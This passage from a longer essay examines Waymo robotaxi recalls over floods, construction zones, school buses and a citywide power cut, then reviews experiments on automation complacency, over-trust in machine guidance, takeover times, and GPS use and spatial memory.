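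The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. Waymo applied an interim remedy the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was likely. This restricted where and when the cars could operate but did not change how they drove, so a car that still met deep water on a faster road could make the same mistake. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator, NHTSA, noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a remedy and required an amended report.

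The interim remedy works only if Waymo can predict the flood. On 20 May a storm hit Atlanta, and an empty Waymo drove into a flooded road and got stuck, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). The Next Web reported that the roads flooded before the National Weather Service issued any flood alert. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that these alerts were only one of its inputs, but the other inputs did not keep the car off the flooded road either. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about floods not caused by weather, such as those from a burst water main.

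In early May, a Waymo in Austin stopped beside floodwater and blocked a lane while human drivers crossed the water without trouble, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. The interim remedy had not changed how the cars drove, so nearly the same software could apparently stop at one flood and drive into another. The type of road may explain the difference, because the recall filing limits the defect to faster roads.

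San Francisco had the same problem on 18 November. A Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from manholes on Oak Street, blocking one of the few passable lanes, according to Barmann's *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (2026). Waymo suspended its Bay Area service at about 11 that morning. The next Monday, it did so before the storms arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

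A driverless car blocking a lane is much better than one in a creek, though it can delay an ambulance. A good human driver can also reverse, take a side street or watch how deep the water comes on the cars ahead. Until driverless cars can do these things reliably, the safest remedy is to keep them off the road during storms, but passengers cannot use them then.

### Construction zones and the freeway ban

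Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 and has stopped it twice since. The table below draws on NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) for the company's June recall, and on Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) and the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* for its November recall.

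| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed freeway lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | It begins installing new software |
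| 25 June | It begins returning to freeways |
| 1 October to 6 November | Cars enter closed lanes eight more times |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the conditions in which its cars may use freeways |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter a construction zone marked with cones |
| 11 November | California bans driverless Waymos from its freeways, and Waymo suspends freeway rides everywhere |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles, with no final remedy |

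The Phoenix closures were planned, so an up-to-date map could have kept the cars off the ramps. The cars could also have avoided the construction zones by recognising the signs, but they did not. A driverless car needs both an up-to-date map and the ability to recognise signs, because road crews also close lanes at short notice and sometimes put up signs badly.

Waymo said its cars in the Bay Area had failed to recognise the construction zone, wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The second error might, for example, lead a car to drive through a gap between cones to get round a slow truck. Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, said his taxi sped up as it passed construction signs and flashing lights. Police chased the taxi before it left the freeway, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

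The June software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ability to help cars that had entered a construction zone. A car that misinterprets the cones may still fail to detect the zone, and so may not slow down.

The eight autumn entries appear to include three cars that drove into a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Rivers says it moved briefly onto the shoulder. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

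California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, responded on 11 November by adding a freeway ban to Waymo's permit. It called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that cars had entered construction zones again after Waymo's earlier corrections. The ban will remain until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides the same day in all five areas that had them, from Miami to the Bay Area (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

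The two recalls list 24 cases of cars entering closed roads or lanes. If the three cars at Burlingame are among them, 18 of the 24 happened on four days, in groups of five, seven, three and three. Waymo told Potter that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents", but this clustering suggests otherwise, since random errors would be more spread out. These cars ran almost the same software and met similar closures on the same day, so whatever led one car into a closure was likely to lead others into one too.

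Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, welcomed the ban as firmer than earlier responses, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). It seems right to make Waymo show that its next correction works before the cars return, since they entered closed lanes again after corrections in April, June and early November, and the ban's main drawback is longer trips for passengers. A reasonable objection is that the ban could cause crashes by sending passengers back to human drivers, if Waymo's cars are safer on freeways overall. Nobody outside the company can check whether they are, because it has not published a separate crash rate for freeways.

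### Conflicting priorities at school buses

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) describes Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025, the clearest example of how one priority can override another. American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars stopped or began to stop, then sometimes drove on while the arm was still out.

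Waymo had long designed its software to keep cars from getting in the way of buses. In August 2025 it released a version that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software could determine that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus and should move.

An example with invented numbers shows how a change in prediction can do this. Suppose the software assigns a penalty of 10 to passing a stopped school bus and a penalty of 20 to blocking a bus that is about to leave. If it estimates a 10 percent chance that the bus is about to leave, staying put has an expected penalty of 2, so the car waits. If a new prediction method raises that estimate to 60 percent, the expected penalty for staying rises to 12 and the car goes. The penalties are unchanged, and the new method might even be more accurate on average, so engineers who tested only the predictions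 could miss the problem.

Waymo changed the software so that its vehicles no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a bus. This is similar to setting a maximum level of danger when planning a route. The company installed the fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025.

Waymo's software fix does not seem to have stopped its taxis from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The NTSB is investigating others from 12 and 14 January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of the fix, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the known violations had come after it, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school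 bus safety violations*.

The fix may have failed, or it may have removed only one of several reasons why the cars pass buses. There is some evidence for the second explanation. Waymo attributed 12 police citations to the defect, but Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by 24 November 2025, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from an NHTSA official (Topka, 2025). The other incidents either led to no citation or had another cause. In at least one later incident, a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer, which a change to the car's priorities would not prevent.

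Waymo replies that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and because police can issue a citation only if someone sees or records the violation and reports it. Education Week (2026) found that the Austin and Atlanta districts had reported violations to the police, while Los Angeles had none on record. A better test would compare the share of stopped school buses that Waymo's cars passed illegally before and after the fix.

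Another Waymo recall, filed on 19 November 2026, concerned a collision in May. The car stopped correctly at an officer's hand signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer. When the road ahead cleared, the car set off without permission and collided with another vehicle, according to Tiền Phong. The software had not kept the order to stop in force while the officer was out of sight. Waymo completed an update on 6 November and knows of no other collision with this cause.

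### A power cut that stopped cars across a city

On 20 December 2025 a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo taxis stopped in the road or pulled over with their hazard lights on, and some blocked junctions. Waymo suspended the service until the next evening, according to Fortune (2025).

The cars were designed to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Sometimes a car sent remote staff a request to confirm its choice before it proceeded. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time too many requests came in at once, and some cars waited in traffic for a response.

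A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and usually receive 10. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait 15 minutes. Even if requests then fall back to 10 a minute, clearing the backlog takes another half hour. Cars waiting in a junction can also block others, which may then need help too.

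In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that pictures of the power cut show some driverless taxis blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first instead of answering requests in order of arrival. He also questions whether a car that waits in a live lane should count as fully automated. A fully automated car is supposed to reach a safe state without human help, and a human driver would not normally stop in a live lane.

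The power cut also shows why an average failure rate can mislead a city. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each car gets stuck in traffic on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, about one car gets stuck each day, and the chance of ten or more on the same day is about one in nine million. If all the failures have the same cause, no car gets stuck for 999 days and then all 1,000 get stuck together. The average is the same in both cases, but 1,000 cars stuck at once can block ambulances across the city.

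A fault can persist across generations of equipment. Waymo's flood recall and its November closed-lane recall both cover its fifth- and sixth-generation systems, although these have different sensors. A bad update can also reach every car, as the school-bus release did, but so can a good one. After the power cut, Waymo began giving the whole fleet information about regional outages so that cars could cross dark junctions with less hesitation. Nobody could retrain several thousand human drivers that quickly, but the update does not help with a problem Waymo has not foreseen.

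### Low crash rates and missing denominators

Waymo's recalls are compatible with its low crash rates because a car can be very safe on ordinary roads and bad at something it rarely meets. Suppose a driverless car has 95 percent fewer crashes per mile than a human driver on 99.9 percent of its miles, but ten times as many on the rest. If the human rate is 1 throughout, the car's overall rate is:

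$$0.999 \times 0.05 + 0.001 \times 10 \approx 0.06$$

The car is still 94 percent safer on average. The danger in the remaining 0.1 percent of miles barely affects the total, but it could fall mainly on one group, such as road workers.

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, so its headline figure would not have changed even if one of its cars had hit a road crew on Route 101. The 11 autumn entries into closed lanes caused no collisions or injuries, but they still matter, since a car that enters a closed lane at speed may hit no one only because no one is there.

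The number of vehicles in a recall mostly reflects the size of the fleet rather than the seriousness of the fault. When every car runs the same software, a fault seen only once can lead to a recall of the whole fleet. An earlier Waymo software recall, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covered 1,212 vehicles, and the latest ones cover 4,488.

The filings also do not show how often the cars handled the same situation correctly. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have driven some 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or about one closed-lane entry per 2 million miles. But most of those miles were probably on city streets, away from closed freeway lanes. The recall counts would be the same if the cars met 1,100 closures in that time and entered one in every 100, or met 110,000 and entered one in every 10,000. The risk to road workers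 would be very different in the two cases.

Crash counts have the same weakness. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo was involved in 536 of California's 572 automated-vehicle crashes by 19 November 2026, but gives no mileage. Waymo has by far the largest service, so it would have most of the crashes even if its cars were the safest. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling.

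The number of recalls is a poor way to compare companies, because a small operator may meet few road closures and one that monitors its cars badly may have nothing to report. NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab the day after its launch in Austin, when the car had almost no public record to compare.

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car operated by Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to make them stay in place after such a crash, and estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. That range is very wide, but regulators can check it against later driving. Waymo could publish more useful figures for closed lanes by reporting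 how many closures its cars encounter and how many they enter.

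## Experiments on people who follow or supervise machine guidance

Most navigation systems still rely on a person to catch their mistakes. Unlike accident investigators, experimenters can measure how often people miss these mistakes and whether they would catch more without the machine. They present the same fault to dozens of people, give some of them an automated aid, and count how many in each group notice it.

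### Bainbridge's argument

Many of these experiments test part of an argument about industrial plants that Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much of the job as possible. The operator loses the easy parts of the job and keeps an odd collection of hard tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate.

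The operator has to take over in hard cases, which requires skill that fades without practice. Since a takeover usually means that something has gone wrong, it demands more skill than usual from an operator who is out of practice. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators in plants run by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds must act on very little information.

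Between takeovers, the operator has to watch the system. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, much as the Royal Majesty's officers did with their hourly plots.

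The operator is also a poor judge of the computer's decisions. The plant's owners installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. The computer may also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument relied on other people's studies, and later experiments support some parts of it better than others.

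### Watching a machine that watches the gauges

In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) tested how well people supervise automation. They gave 24 adults three tasks to do at once on a computer screen. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in two tanks by hand, while supervising software that monitored four gauges. Across the gauges, 16 faults occurred every ten minutes. The software normally corrected them, but when it failed, the participant had ten seconds to notice the fault and press a key. Participants knew that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch what it missed.

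For some participants, the software caught the same number of faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 of 16 or 9 of 16. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. Participants with the alternating software soon detected more than 80 percent of the faults it missed, while the detection rate of those with consistent software stayed low. In the last 20 minutes, the software caught no faults. Participants used to consistent software then improved, but their detection rate remained below that of the other group.

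The number of failures does not seem to explain the gap. Among people with consistent software, those who had to catch seven faults in each block did no better than those who had to catch two. People with alternating software were more vigilant, yet they steered and managed fuel no worse. The researchers had predicted this result, reasoning that people form an early judgement of a machine and stop revising it if the machine never changes. The evidence fits that idea, although the groups were small. Participants were also told to focus on the steering and the fuel, so some who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions.

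Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in the journal article that followed in 1993 that people detected failures very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. This counts against the simplest version of Bainbridge's claim, that people can't watch machines. People in this laboratory had trouble when they also had other tasks. But pilots, ships' officers and drivers nearly always have other tasks, and Bainbridge was writing about displays on which very little happens, whereas these gauges went wrong more than once a minute.

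### Silence and wrong advice

Researchers call it an omission error when people miss a problem because an automated aid missed it, and a commission error when they follow the aid's incorrect instructions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that measured both.

Eighty students flew a simple simulator for a little over an hour, keeping a target centred while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced when to press a button and which one. The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction at six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

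| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that it missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events at which it gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid overlooked 41 percent of the events that the aid missed, compared with 3 percent for students without it. They also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. They still did better overall because the aid helped them with many ordinary events.

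Whether such an aid improves safety depends on how much harm each kind of error does. This aid led to about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about 6 fewer on events where it failed. It would therefore do more harm than good if an error caused by the aid were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an ordinary one, and a pilot who follows a computer towards the wrong beacon can do far more harm than that. But real equipment fails much less often. If the aid failed at one event in 1,000 and people responded to it in the same way, an error caused by the aid would have to be about 250 times as harmful as an ordinary one to cancel the benefit.

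The students obeyed the aid even though they believed it made mistakes. They underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 82 percent when it was 94 percent. Students who thought the aid was wrong more often obeyed fewer of its wrong instructions, but the cause could run either way, since people who check more also find more mistakes.

### Professional pilots

Experienced pilots also acted on false messages. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which airline pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays similar to a Boeing 747-400's. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the aircraft's alerting system falsely reported a fire, almost all of the pilots shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such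 a message was not enough by itself, and that without other signs of fire it would be safer to leave the engine running.

Acting on the message at once had some justification, because a real fire can destroy an aircraft and this one could fly safely with one engine off. But the pilots had rejected that argument when they had time to think. In a study by other researchers, 75 percent of crews with equipment that automatically sensed the problem shut down an engine, compared with 25 percent of pilots using paper checklists.

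Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for how they used the automation had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, regardless of what the experimenters had told them. This is weak evidence that accountability helps, because conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The pilots also tended to "remember" signs they had expected to see but that had not been there, so a crew's honest account of what they saw before an accident may be wrong.

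### A robot guide in a smoky corridor

In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested whether people would stop following a guide they had just seen make mistakes. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" led each participant to a conference room to fill in a survey. For half of them, the robot guided badly. Then artificial smoke filled the corridor and set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot, now brightly lit, was pointing to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway they had come in by. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it.

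Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports 42 volunteers across all versions of the experiment, most of them students. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which sometimes entered the wrong room and circled twice before finding the right one. In another version, it stopped moving and an experimenter said it had broken down. People began to doubt the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency itself, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

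All 13 people whom the robot had guided badly still followed it, but with so few people the true share could be as low as 79 percent. Following it was also not clearly a mistake, because the back exit was real and someone facing smoke on the way they came in has a reason to try another way out. The version with the dark room is better evidence of misplaced trust because participants could see that the advice was bad, though fewer people took part in it.

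In a larger study, *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023), a smoke alarm went off without warning while the 112 participants thought they were taking part in a different experiment. The robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit, and about 95 percent followed it. This makes it much less likely that the first result was a fluke.

### Taking back control of a car

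Drivers who take over from an automated car also face Bainbridge's problem, and they have very little time to respond. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond, but the averages for individual groups ranged from under one second to almost 20. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or doing something else that they had to look at. Those who had already taken over in the same experiment were quicker.

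A car at 70 mph travels about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds, the average takeover time, but allowing only that long would leave many drivers too little time. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. Even with nothing else to do, they took between about 2 and about 26 seconds. Some were presumably in no hurry, but drivers may also feel no urgency when a car needs them to take over within five seconds.

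These times also usually end when the driver first steers, brakes or switches off the automation. A driver can grab the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane, so quick reactions don't refute Bainbridge's point that people need time to learn what has been happening before they can decide well.

### When checking less is sensible

Automation complacency and automation bias are different faults, although one often leads to the other. Complacency is checking too little, while bias is acting on the machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, in place of other evidence, which may happen even after checking. For example, a pilot shows complacency by never looking at the fuel gauge, and bias by seeing that the gauge contradicts the computer and believing the computer anyway.

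It can also be right to trust a machine and check it less. Suppose a delivery driver can compare the app's route with a printed map before each trip, which takes one minute. The app's route is wrong on one trip in 500, and the map always reveals it. If a wrong route wastes an hour, the check saves on average:

$$\frac{60}{500} = 0.12 \text{ minutes per trip}$$

Each check takes a full minute, so the driver should stop checking. Not checking will lead the driver down the wrong road about once in 500 trips, but it is still the right policy. If the driver delivers to remote farms, where a wrong route can mean being stranded for 24 hours (1,440 minutes), each check saves 1,440 ÷ 500, or 2.88 minutes, on average. That is more than the minute it takes, so skipping the check would be complacent even though the app is just as reliable as before.

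Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised a general objection of this kind in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They argued that researchers cannot demonstrate complacency by counting missed faults, and must first work out how often an ideal observer would have looked. Someone watching several things cannot look at them all at once, so even an ideal observer will miss some faults. In the experiment with the four gauges, a fault disappeared after ten seconds. If the steering and fuel tasks left time for only one glance at the gauges every 20 seconds, an ideal observer would have missed half the faults.

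The experiment's results partly answer Moray and Inagaki's objection. People with alternating software caught far more faults without doing the other tasks any worse, so the other participants could apparently have looked more often without hurting their performance on those tasks. The objection is hardest to reconcile with the results for people whose software always missed seven faults in 16. They had more to gain from watching than people with alternating software, which missed fewer faults on average, yet they still watched badly. This would be strong evidence of complacency if the groups had been larger.

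Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) answered the objection more directly in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. They gave 24 people an aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system, and worked out beforehand which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis. They then counted how many of those readings each participant looked at, including when the aid was right. Participants checked too little by this standard, and those who accepted a false diagnosis had generally checked least. The method distinguishes poor checking from bad luck, but its standard is the checking needed to be certain, which is not always worth the time, as the delivery driver's case shows.

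### Measured effects of the remedies

Telling people to check machine guidance does little. In Skitka's second experiment, 144 students used the same simulator, some alone and some in pairs. Telling them that they must verify every instruction made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Adding a second crew member didn't help either, although that person also had a stack of multiplication problems to do. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar problem on the Royal Majesty, where each officer assumed that the others were getting the ship's position from different sources.

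Teaching the students about the two kinds of error worked better. Those who had this lesson obeyed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, about a third fewer than the 3.84 obeyed after ordinary training. The lesson did not help with events that the aid missed, a pattern that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in a journal article. This is probably because a trained person can check a wrong instruction but has no cue to check anything when the aid is silent.

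Experiencing a machine's failures in training may lead people to check it more than a warning does. Bahner's participants who had experienced rare failures of the aid during training later checked its diagnoses significantly more than those who had only been told that it could fail. Even the participants who had experienced failures did not check everything.

Making a machine less consistent kept people alert in the gauge experiment, but it is a bad bargain for a good machine. The alternating software caught 71.9 percent of faults on average. If a person catches 80 percent of the rest, the two together catch:

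$$71.9 + 0.8 \times 28.1 \approx 94.4 \text{ percent}$$

Software that always catches 99 percent does better than that without a human monitoring it. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which people with a computer aid did worse than people without one, because they still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer.

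Handing the task back to the person now and then does not require making the machine worse. In another experiment that Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992, 18 people repeatedly did a task by hand for ten minutes, let software do it for ten and then took it back. They did not perform significantly worse after the break. This shows that short handovers do little harm, but not that they make people better at catching failures. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift. Some operators would welcome this, since she knew of a plant where the night shift switched the process to manual when no manager was there.

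A machine can also display how uncertain its output is. *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with 59 drivers in a simulated automated car in snow. Drivers who saw a continuous display of how well the car could drive itself took control faster when needed than those who didn't, although they spent more time looking away from the road. This is the most promising of the remedies because it shows people when to check instead of requiring them to check all the time. It works only if the machine can detect its own problems; a receiver that has accepted false satellite signals, for example, would show high confidence in the wrong position.

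Attention monitoring, in which the car reminds drivers to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, doesn't always make them understand the system's limits. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested this on a track. After half an hour of nearly faultless automated driving, the car in front moved aside to reveal a stationary car or a large bag in the lane. The reminders had kept drivers watching the road and holding the wheel, and drivers had received clear instructions about the system's limits, but 21 of 76 still crashed while looking at the obstacle. Many had apparently come to expect that the car would deal with it, which a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can't detect.

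### What a laboratory cannot reproduce

These experiments differ most from real work in the time between failures. Skitka's aid made 12 mistakes in 67 minutes, or about one every five and a half minutes. The more reliable software in the gauge experiment failed twice every ten minutes. The Royal Majesty's equipment had worked well for three and a half years. Volunteers cannot spend that long in a simulator, and someone who saw a failure that morning is likely to be more alert than an officer who has not seen one since the previous year. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still be a problem with automation that was at least 99 percent reliable, but they did not test this in their experiment.

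Each participant can also be surprised by a first failure only once, because afterward they know what the experiment is about. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than one person in 100 would miss a first failure, researchers would need to test about 300 people and see no misses. Most of the experiments here had between 24 and 144 participants, which is enough to show that people often miss failures but too few to establish that supervisors are reliable.

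Volunteers have less to lose than a working crew, and many of those described here were students with at most ten minutes' practice. Real danger might make people more careful, and professionals know their equipment far better. The pilots who shut down an engine on a false alarm show that expertise alone doesn't prevent such mistakes, but they too were in a simulator. The aids in these experiments also only gave short messages or pointed at a door, whereas Google's Gemini can explain a route in fluent sentences, which people may find harder to doubt.

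The setting can reverse a result. In earlier simulation studies without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. But when the Georgia Tech group staged a fire with smoke in the corridor, everyone in the main experiment followed the robot even after it had made mistakes. A designer who had only the simulation studies would have concluded that a guide's visible mistakes are enough to make people cautious.

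## Studies of lost navigation skill and spatial memory

An hour-long experiment can show that people miss a machine's mistakes, but not whether years of following machines make them worse at finding their own way. Bainbridge expected an operator's skills to fade without practice. People often merge three claims about navigation devices: that travellers learn less about a route while a device guides them, that habitual users navigate worse than other people, and that using guidance causes a lasting decline in ability. These differences matter to anyone who counts on a person as the backup. A driver who learned little on one trip can pay more attention on the next, but one whose ability has declined will still navigate badly when the device is off.

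### What people learn on a guided trip

In 2008 Ishikawa and colleagues had three groups walk six routes. One group followed a GPS device, another used maps, and the third walked each route unaided after an experimenter had led them along it once. At each destination, participants pointed back towards the start and drew the route. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) reports that the GPS group did both less accurately than the group the experimenter had led. The comparison slightly favours the latter group, because they had walked every route twice.

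*GPS use and navigation ability*, a 2024 review of 23 studies by Miola, Muffato and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people with turn-by-turn directions made fewer navigation errors than people with a map or a compass, but learned the layout less well. Across six experiments on layout learning, GPS users did worse in two, better in two and about the same in two. The two favourable results are weak. In one, participants could still use the device while researchers tested them. In the other, GPS users drew more paths on their maps but no more landmarks. Guidance therefore probably reduces learning, but six experiments with such different tasks cannot establish by how much.

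One likely reason is that a guided traveller has no decisions to make. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, scanned the brains of 24 people as they watched films of routes through Soho, in London. The participants had learned the streets in person the day before. On five routes they chose which way to turn at each junction to reach a goal, and on the other five the researchers told them which button to press.

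When the film entered a new street on the self-navigated routes, activity in the right posterior hippocampus, part of a brain region essential for memory of places, tracked the change in the number of onward streets. For example, activity increased when the film moved from a street with two connections into one with five. The researchers found no such relation on the instructed routes, which fits the idea that people stop working through their options when someone else chooses for them. But lower activity in a region during one task does not necessarily mean that the region has become less able. The participants also already knew the streets, and the study measured their brain activity, not what they learned or forgot.

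### Whether habitual users navigate worse

Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and estimated each driver's lifetime hours of GPS use. One test used a virtual maze with 12 paths leading out from the centre and landmarks such as pyramids in the distance. The drivers saw the paths two at a time and learned which path in each pair held an object. The researchers then regrouped the paths into new pairs. A driver who had learned to go left on seeing the pyramids would tend to choose wrongly, while one who knew where the path lay among the landmarks would still find the object.

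Drivers with more hours of GPS use did somewhat worse on the first trial after the regrouping. In a second maze they noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps. The correlations were small, though. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common. The strongest link with lifetime GPS hours, for landmarks noticed, was −0.26:

$$(-0.26)^2 \approx 0.07$$

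GPS hours accounted for about 7 percent of the differences between drivers in how many landmarks they noticed. Lifetime GPS hours were not significantly linked to six of the 11 measures.

Later studies used larger groups or different tests. Topete, He and colleagues (2024) asked 249 students how much they depended on GPS and had 61 of them learn the layout of a virtual campus (*How is GPS used?*). Yavuz, He and colleagues (2024) tested 822 people with a phone game whose scores predict real-world wayfinding (*Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation*). Morrissey, Jeffs and colleagues (2025) studied 895 drivers aged 65 or over (*GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*).

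| Study | Link between GPS use and tested ability | Link between GPS use and self-rated sense of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Dahmani and Bohbot, lifetime hours | −0.20 to −0.26 on five of 11 measures | None (0.07) |
| Topete and colleagues, dependence | −0.34 | −0.56 |
| Yavuz and colleagues, reliance | None significant | Not given |
| Morrissey and colleagues, frequency | None significant | Frequent users rate themselves lower |
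| Miola and colleagues, pooled | −0.18 for knowledge of layout; 0.07 for wayfinding, not significant | −0.25 |

GPS use generally correlates more strongly with low self-ratings of sense of direction than with poor test results. This may be partly because the questionnaires overlap. Dahmani and Bohbot's scale of GPS dependence includes an item about getting lost easily without GPS, which is close to asking about sense of direction. Scores on that scale had a correlation of −0.58 with self-rated sense of direction, while hours of GPS use had almost no correlation with it.

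The 95 percent interval for the pooled estimate on layout knowledge runs from −0.28 to −0.08, so the link is probably real but small. For wayfinding it runs from −0.28 to 0.41, which leaves open whether GPS users do better or worse. Miola and colleagues rated about 69 percent of the studies as having a moderate or high risk of bias. They also combined experiments on guided trips with questionnaires about everyday habits, so the pooled estimate of −0.18 does not separate the effect of a guided trip from the link with habitual use.

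Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people. In *Habitual Use of Navigation Systems Impairs Spatial Learning Depending on Navigation Strategy*, Ying, Hilton and Fabrikant (2026) had 45 pedestrians walk two unfamiliar routes on three separate days. Habitual users of navigation systems learned the routes less well only if they normally relied on a map-based strategy. They learned the overall layout less well only if they were using a mobile map at the time. The subgroups in a 45-person sample are small, so other researchers should test these findings.

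### Whether guidance causes a lasting decline

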